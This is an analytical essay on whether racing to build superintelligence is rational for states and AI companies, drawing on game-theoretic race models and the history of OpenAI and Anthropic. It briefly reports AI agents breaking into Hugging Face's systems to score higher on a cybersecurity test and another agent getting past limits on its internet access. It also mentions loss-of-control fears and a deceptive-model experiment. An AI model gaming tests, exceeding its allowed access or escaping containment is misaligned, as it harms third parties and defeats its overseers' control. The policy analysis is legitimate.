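In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions made by advocates of racing and argue that racing is still a mistake. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to jump, because rivals could keep up or intervene if it grew gradually, and the technology would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this advantage and care most about survival. If China did not understand it, China would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat.

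From these two assumptions they derive three dangers.

A state that expects to lose permanently has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the rival finishes its project. It might limit itself to cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the other side shows similar restraint. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, writing that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous" and that states will want to disable enemy computing clusters before one state gains a permanent lead.

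Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but that is unlikely because the projects need so much power and so many chips. Or China might hold back because it thinks it can still win, but if it were close enough to think so, the United States would have no lead to use for more careful work on AI. The long lead that would allow such work is also the one most likely to provoke an attack.

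A rival is more likely to attack the more strongly it holds the lock-in belief. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will gain permanent dominance, that an attack would halve this chance, and that a nuclear war would be exactly as bad as permanent subjection. Attacking is then worthwhile if the risk of nuclear war is below about 43%. If China thinks the chance of permanent dominance is only 10%, the risk of nuclear war has to be below about 5%. A government that is certain of lock-in might therefore risk war, but one with moderate doubts would need to be very confident that the conflict would stay small.

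Rendall and colleagues think governments will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computer research. They add that this could change if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war partly about AI.

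Aschenbrenner's deal is meant to reassure China, and a believable promise of non-interference would lower that 60%. But nobody could enforce the promise once the United States was dominant, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can outweigh a threat to survival. They also point out that advocates of the plan have given China reasons for alarm. In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote of an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

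**Loss of control.** Katzke and Futerman argue that the first assumption increases the danger of a superintelligence escaping control, though they don't estimate how likely that is. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. They also argue, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage makes control harder to keep. In *The Race to What?* (2026), the educator Stefan Bauschard similarly asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer mattered. He agrees, however, that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

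The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the point about likelihood is weaker. An advocate of racing could accept that a fast race doubles the risk and still think it rises only from 1% to 2%.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could rationally accept a much larger risk. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. The United States would then race because racing is the smaller risk.

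The case for racing in this example is sensitive to the probabilities assumed. Waiting would be the better choice if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10%. Even without an agreement, waiting would be better if the chance that racing starts a ruinous war were above about 11%. Neither change requires the United States to trust China completely.

**Concentration of power at home.** Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could beat every foreign army could also overpower everyone else in their own country. The controller might be a company, the head of a project or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman add that a race forces developers to work quickly and secretly, which leaves little room for public oversight.

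The prospect of a takeover at home makes winning less attractive, but it has little effect on how carefully a state would race. If a state values victory as a democracy at 100, a rival's victory at 10 and a disaster at 0, its enmity in the 2013 model is 0.9. If it comes to believe that its own victory has a 50% chance of ending in a domestic dictatorship, which it also values at 10, the value of winning drops to 55. Enmity falls only to 0.82, because a disaster now destroys less value as well. In a race between two such states, with μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 44% to 39%.

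The effect on the choice between racing and a treaty is much larger. If the state values the present situation at 60, it would once have given up a treaty for a certain victory worth 100, but it has no reason to do so now that victory is worth only 55.

### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

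The figure is low because being left behind (0) is rated only slightly worse than a race (1). A government that believes in lock-in might disagree strongly with that rating, since a race at least gives it a chance of winning. If being left behind were worth −20, the state would need to be about 72% confident that its rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the three dangers make a race nearly as bad as defeat, so the argument depends on how large those dangers are.

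Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty for a different reason. He thinks a state that cheated on a superintelligence agreement and got a few months ahead could win everything, just as a few secret bombs would have given a huge advantage if the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to have no nuclear weapons. The two countries could safely reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each still had thousands of weapons, so cheating would have gained little. Katzke and Futerman think states would have little reason to cheat on a superintelligence agreement, because a cheater would still face an attack, a loss of control or a coup.

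Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about catching cheaters. An inspection has to show whether a state is keeping the agreement without exposing its other military secrets. Drawing on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, they say this is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when it isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous, visible data centres and nobody would yet depend on what it produced.

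Vaynman and Volpe themselves are more pessimistic in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are closely connected and often work in the same way. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware.

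At the moment, the pessimistic view fits the facts better. The companies most likely to build a superintelligence train their commercial models in the same kind of data centres they would use for it, and each model they sell is a step towards the next. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not which project is running inside. An agreement could instead limit the computing power used by any one project, but Katzke and Futerman accept that this would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed less computing power.

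### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could create stability. They describe a situation in which no state tries to get a monopoly on superintelligence because its rivals threaten to sabotage any attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and military.

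Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that, without such a deterrent, officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Sabotage is a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation because a state that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while a state whose AI project is sabotaged loses some equipment and time. Suppose a state values a monopoly at 100 and would lose 5 if its project were sabotaged. Trying for the monopoly is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than about 95% of the time. Belief in lock-in makes deterrence necessary but also harder to achieve, because if a state that holds it values the monopoly at 1,000, sabotage has to work about 99.5% of the time to deter that state.

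Sabotage seems unlikely to be that reliable. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose reply is titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". The saboteur also has to notice the bid for monopoly in time, which could be hard because the most important progress might be in software and leave no visible sign outside the building.

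Karl Mueller, in another essay from the 2025 collection, points out that victims may be unable to prove who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination. That makes sabotage safer for the attacker, but less useful as a warning. If a training run fails and its owners blame an engineering fault, they will just start it again.

### Could a state live with coming second?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power. According to the editors of the 2025 collection, he argues that AGI would not let anyone destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find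 other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction and turn societies against themselves.

If Fearon is right, a country that lost the race could still protect itself from invasion, so states would have much less reason to race or to attack the leader. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, because humans might be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do to nuclear weapons than gorillas are at guessing how humans could defeat gorillas. Fearon's argument is stronger when the leader is only a few months ahead than when it has the more distant future systems that Rendall and colleagues have in mind.

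Mueller adds that what leaders believe matters more than what is true. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear weapons are about to become useless may still attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else's AI can do, and suggests that getting through it faster and more openly could help. Miles Brundage replies that speed is already making companies careless. The editors note that Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which competition may discourage.

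A state could also prepare for losing the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think that an all-out race, driven by the expectation that the winner would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would endanger the United States. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its rivals, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

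In the race models, this raises the value of losing. If two rivals each value winning at 100 and a disaster at 0, and preparation raises the value of losing from 10 to 50, their enmity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. In the two-team version of the 2013 model used above, the chance of disaster then falls from 44% to zero. Each state could start preparing without the other's agreement.

The strategy fails if the winner's advantage is too great to resist, so it helps most when lock-in is possible but not inevitable. It can also weaken deterrence by sabotage, which works only if AI projects are easy to damage. A country that protects its data centres can survive an attack, but it can also continue a bid for monopoly that its rivals want to stop.

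### What do Washington and Beijing say they want?

President Trump's language sounds like the lock-in belief, but neither he nor his administration says in the following statements that the result would be permanent. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote from a *New York Times* report of September 2026. His administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and has announced that it wants "global AI dominance". In remarks quoted by Banyan Hill, Trump said that failing to win would put the United States in "a very bad position", which a country can recover from.

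American policy looks more like an effort to stay ahead in the ordinary economic and military sense. The 2025 plan promotes exports of American AI technology, and the government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected whoever built superintelligence first to win everything would have little reason to sell its main rival the means to build it. Executive Order 14363, which Trump signed in November 2025, compares its programme to the Manhattan Project, but the programme's purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman likewise wrote that most American politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

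Some people in government have known the stronger idea for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the small group of officials behind the chip export controls of October 2022. The group included Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. But export controls also make sense to someone who only wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, also urges military commanders to see the competition over AGI as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization", though this is its author's opinion, not policy.

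China's public goals are even further from lock-in. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its more recent AI+ Initiative prioritises using AI throughout the economy and the state. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, as saying that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance through superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes this story.

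Anthropic, which has such an interest, describes China as highly motivated to lead. It points to tens of billions of dollars in state investment, the use of AI against minorities in Xinjiang, and the army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is evidence of a serious military and economic competitor, but it doesn't show that China's leaders expect one winner to control the future. Anthropic doesn't claim they do, and it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side would have won for good.

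The American case for racing depends on China trying to build superintelligence first. If China is not trying, Rendall and colleagues warn that racing could create a rival. Aschenbrenner expected China to join in even if the United States did not race, once it saw how valuable the technology had become. The reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is slight evidence for his view. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had set up an automatic Gatling gun. The analyst was alarmed by the model itself, which the United States would have built even if no one in Washington had talked about winning.

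## Is racing rational for an AI company that holds the belief?

An AI company that believes in lock-in has two reasons to finish first. It might keep the market for itself, and it would stop someone worse from deciding the future. Both are reasons to go faster, so the company's speed alone doesn't show which one motivates it. But a company that cares about profit could accept a slowdown that left its market share unchanged. One that fears a worse winner would want to know who was likely to win instead, and might step aside for a rival it trusted.

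Profit gives an AI company a strong motive to race even without any belief about the far future. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue, and that a company can stay at the frontier only by releasing them in a steady, overlapping sequence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. He links this partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to a strong model from OpenAI. He also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. It can't cancel most of that spending, so it would still have to pay during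 a pause.

Mowshowitz reads the final filing to mean that Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. So a company could build self-improving AI, which makes lock-in plausible, just to keep its customers.

### The saviour premium

In the basic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an AGI is equally likely to go wrong whoever deploys it, so the damage from a disaster cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. David Tan then changes one assumption, and lets a developer think that it is more careful than its rival. Let π_self be the chance that its own AGI works as intended, and π_rival the chance that the rival's does. If the winner takes everything, leading is better than following by

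π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival),

where V is the value of a working AGI, I is the cost of deploying it and D is the damage from a disaster. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the expected damage that the developer thinks it would prevent by deploying before its rival does.

Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and a company gives its own AGI a 50% chance of working as intended. If it thinks its rival is just as careful, it would rather lead once V passes 20. If it gives the rival's AGI only a 45% chance, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls to 10. At 40%, the premium is 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the company would rather lead for any positive V.

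When D is 1,000, a difference of one percentage point is enough to lower the threshold to zero. A worse disaster therefore makes a developer deploy sooner, if the developer thinks it is safer than its rivals. The people who most fear AI and least trust their rivals' precautions have the strongest reason to deploy first. Tan thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have all justified their speed this way.

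The premium applies only if the rival will deploy even if the company waits. If the rival would wait as long as the company did, there would be no disaster to prevent, however careless the rival was.

The company also has to estimate its chance of building advanced AI safely while racing, because its good intentions help only if they still make it safer than its rivals under that pressure. A laboratory with a 60% chance given plenty of time might have only a 44% chance if it had to hurry to win, which would make it slightly more dangerous than a rival at 45%.

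### When every company thinks it is the careful one

If two AI companies want different futures, each has reason to fear the other's victory, because it would lose something if the other won. But if each also believes that its own AI is less likely to cause a disaster than the other's, at least one of them is wrong and overestimates how much its own victory would reduce that risk.

Suppose each company's AGI has a 50% chance of working as intended, but each company believes its rival's has only a 40% chance. With I at 10 and D at 100, the threshold falls from 20 to zero for both, even though the world is equally safe whichever company wins. Racing may well make the world less safe, because hurrying leaves less time for safety research. If every two years of work removes half of the remaining danger, a company that deploys after one year instead of two lowers its chance of success from 50%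 to 29%, which is below the 40% its rival gave it.

Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", a term that Bostrom and colleagues introduced in 2016. The curse can arise when several well-intentioned people can each act alone in a way that affects everyone. Suppose five companies independently test an unsafe system, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 67%. The most optimistic company in effect decides for all five, so this can happen even if none of them is greedy or reckless.

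In Tan's race, the company most eager to deploy is likely to be the one that most overrates its own care relative to everyone else's, so the race is a bad way to choose who builds the first AGI. A company's own staff mostly can't correct this error, because they know their own precautions in detail and much less about their rivals'. An outside evaluator who inspected every company by the same standard could correct some of it.

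### What OpenAI's founders feared

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. A month later, Altman proposed a mission to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious.

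Musk's main worry was DeepMind, which Google owned. In February 2016, Greg Brockman, another founder, asked him whether to raise pay offers to recruits. In the reply, Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy", and told Brockman to go higher because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". This is good evidence that the fear of a rival's permanent control affected a decision, because Musk expressed it privately and it was part of his reason for spending more money.

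The same fear soon divided the founders, as two of the people who had joined Musk to keep DeepMind from ruling the world began to worry about him. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email from the 2017 negotiations over who would control OpenAI, in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* quotes their statement that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they also reminded Musk that he was worried about Demis Hassabis of DeepMind creating such a dictatorship.

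In OpenAI's early emails, money appears mainly as a means of building advanced AI. OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. Musk wrote in one email that the project "needs billions per year immediately" (Fortune, 2024). But people who provide billions usually want a return, so a group that starts out fearing that a worse actor will get there first can acquire a commercial motive as well.

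The emails are limited as evidence because OpenAI chose which ones to publish on its blog during a legal dispute with Musk. Musk had also offered to cover whatever part of a $1 billion commitment other donors didn't provide, so his correspondents had a reason to sound as if they shared his worries.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. In the terms of the 2013 race model, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards such a rival. The promise makes sense for a company that fears a bad winner, but very little sense for one that wants the market. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and a company that thinks it is the careful one may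 never find another that qualifies.

### Why Anthropic builds what it warns about

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first. They argued that safety research requires advanced models, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an example. In 2023, a team at Anthropic was trying to build a version of its model Claude with a secret goal, to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Such an experiment needs a model capable of deceiving people, but not the best model in the world, so the need for this research is a reason to stay close to the leader more than to lead.

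The founders also assumed that somebody would build powerful AI whether or not they did. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, calls this the first half of the company's thesis. Altman had started from the same premise in 2015. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In an essay reported on by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also ranked "AI companies themselves" as the next risk after authoritarian states, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

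An Anthropic document for investors, which TechCrunch reported on in 2023, forecast that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This is the closest Anthropic has come to predicting a winner-take-all race, but the claim was about commercial rivals, and a company raising money has a strong incentive to make it. A reader who already believed in lock-in could take the forecast as a deadline for getting ahead.

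So far the forecast looks wrong about any single company. By Epoch AI's index, the lead was still passing between companies in June 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. The forecast may be more accurate for the leading group. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other developers will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

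### When restraint had a price

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised not to release a model it judged too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early retreat from the policy. The company had promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, but in May 2025 it released a third-level model, Claude 4 Opus, without the detailed warning signs it had said the definition would include. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" because in 2024 Anthropic had changed how the levels worked.

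Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, went much further and dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic no longer promised to stop when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy made a rule of the behavior in the race models, where a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, even though it had just stopped promising to pause and its policy did not require the delay. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

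In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI that builds its own successors. According to Fudan University's summary, the company argued that a pause in training by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint pause, because that laboratory would fall behind competitors that carried on. It wanted any pause to be verifiable and to cover leading developers in several countries.

In July, employees of several companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for coordination on the speed of development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of the signatories, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said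 the breach had forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. In August the company announced a two-week halt to part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month.

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training and testing that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

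Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
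- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. The second step would need the American government to exempt the companies from competition law. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model.

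Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though he said companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Later in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got past the limits on its internet access.

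In the autumn, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security problems, and that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training such a model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

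Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety and related work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. On the day Amodei published the essay, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked its rivals to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI did not name a threshold or anyone to enforce it.

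### Can believers stop?

Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that believing in lock-in does not force a company to race as fast as it can. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly as long as the typical model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index.

But the race models leave room for some caution. In the 2013 model, a leader whose position is public gives up part of its lead for safety, and Anthropic was arguably in front. Mowshowitz, writing after the company's October filing, thought it clearly had the best AI model on sale. A leader can give up six weeks, keep the rest of its advantage, and still be racing.

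Some of the delay would also help a company that wanted to win. In its October filing, Anthropic said it had postponed the work so that it could protect the new model's weights from theft. Theft could erase a company's lead, so a company that believes in lock-in has especially strong reason to secure the weights before training the model. The time spent on alignment is better evidence of restraint, but outsiders can't tell how Anthropic divided its time between alignment and security.

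They can't easily check the delay itself either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The author still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. They might have risen anyway, since index funds had to buy them that day, but investors did not seem to think that a six-week delay would cost the company much.

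OpenAI's September stop is in one way harder to reconcile with the view that believers must race, because its rivals kept working. But the stop followed a containment failure, and a company whose agents are escaping its controls has ordinary reasons to stop, including lawsuits and the loss of customers, whether or not it believes in lock-in.

The pauses in 2026 show that companies will give up weeks or months of progress in some circumstances, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do if it thought the delay would make it lose the race. A much clearer counterexample would be a company that believed in lock-in, knew it was behind, and stopped for months while a rival it distrusted carried on, and none of the pauses fit that description.

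The speed at which AI companies are moving is weak evidence that racing is in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse might hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside its own horse by watching other cities pull, so the citizens could all be pulling as hard as they can and making a terrible mistake.

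### Does a careful company make the others more careful?

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company is meant to show that good practices are affordable so that other companies copy them. His defence of this strategy does not depend on Anthropic finishing first. He says it does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which fairly describes what someone motivated by the saviour premium would do.

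He gives recruitment as an example. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Similar pressure can come from customers and the press.

If a rival adopts Anthropic's safety methods, π_rival rises and the saviour premium shrinks, so Anthropic has less reason to hurry. A company that sincerely feared a careless winner should therefore be glad to give its safety methods away.

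There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety commitments. Other leading developers wrote their own policies after Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, and OpenAI matched the promise about evaluators almost immediately in 2026. Keeping that promise has been harder. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has given its evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have commercial secrets to protect. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported that AI capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

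A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it leads, but Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that the strategy still works from there, though less powerfully. When Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" in a thread quoted by The State of AI.

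Whether a careful company helps by entering the race depends on what its rivals would have done without it. Suppose a developer with no competitor would have a 60% chance of building AGI safely. A more careful company enters, and both now have to hurry, which leaves the first developer with a 50% chance and the newcomer with 65%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance of a safe AGI is 57.5%, so the newcomer has made the world slightly less safe, even though it is right that it is the safer of the two. If the newcomer's example had kept the first developer at 56%, the overall chance would have been 60.5%, a slight improvement over the original 60%.

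Amodei claims that Anthropic lowers the total risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. The industry's history gives some reason to doubt the claim. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google, the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI to build a safer company, and Musk later presented xAI as a corrective to both OpenAI and Google. Each new company had a plausible case for being the more responsible one, but also added to the competitive pressure on the others.

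## Do people who hold the belief behave differently?

None of the main exercises and experiments on AI races has cleanly tested whether the lock-in belief changes behaviour, though some come closer than others. A clean test would put two groups of people in the same race and convince only one group that the winner will control the future. There are also real cases, such as Musk's 2016 email telling a colleague to raise pay offers because he feared a DeepMind victory, but a handful of cases isn't enough to tell how often the belief changes what people do.

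### Officials in a simulated crisis

The most direct evidence comes from a role-playing exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. RAND explains that participants in this series of exercises play senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend a course of action to the US president. In Two Moonshots, they first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

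All participants faced the same crisis, but they disagreed about what AGI would do for the country that got it first. Those who thought it would give that country a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

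They also disagreed about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. This fits the 2013 race model, in which enmity depends on both fears.

The exercise can't show that the belief caused the recommendations. Someone who already wanted to confront China might find a first-mover advantage more plausible, or use it as an argument. Recommending an aggressive policy in a game also has no real consequences. And a first-mover advantage could be much weaker than permanent control of the future.

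Two Moonshots probably had a modest number of participants. A later exercise in the series involved 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts over ten runs (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). If the six runs of Two Moonshots were of similar size, about 70 people took part.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, provides weaker evidence. Players run governments or technology companies that compete to develop advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years, and concluded that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. But all the players are in something like a race, so the game can show how people behave in one, but not whether they would behave differently if they thought the prize was smaller. The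 game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may affect what players and organisers notice.

### What the race model predicts

Two recent experiments use a game based on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Their 2020 paper on incentives uses the same model, in which developers copy whichever way of working seems to earn more.

Two developers need W steps to reach a prize, B. Safe work costs c per step and goes at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and goes at speed s. Along the way, the developers share a market worth b per step. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p. Outsiders also sometimes catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing from the market in that step. Some developers always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous step.

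If B/W, the prize per step, is much larger than b, the market hardly matters. Han and colleagues call this the early regime. On average, each step is then worth the following amounts:

- Two safe developers share the prize, so each gets B/2W.
- Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish s times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − p. Each gets (1 − p)sB/2W.
- An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, which is worth (1 − p)sB/W. The safe rival gets nothing.

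Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But if half of developers are safe and half are unsafe, safe work earns more only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, as in the 2020 paper. B/W appears in every payoff, so it cancels out, and making the prize a thousand times larger would not change either threshold.

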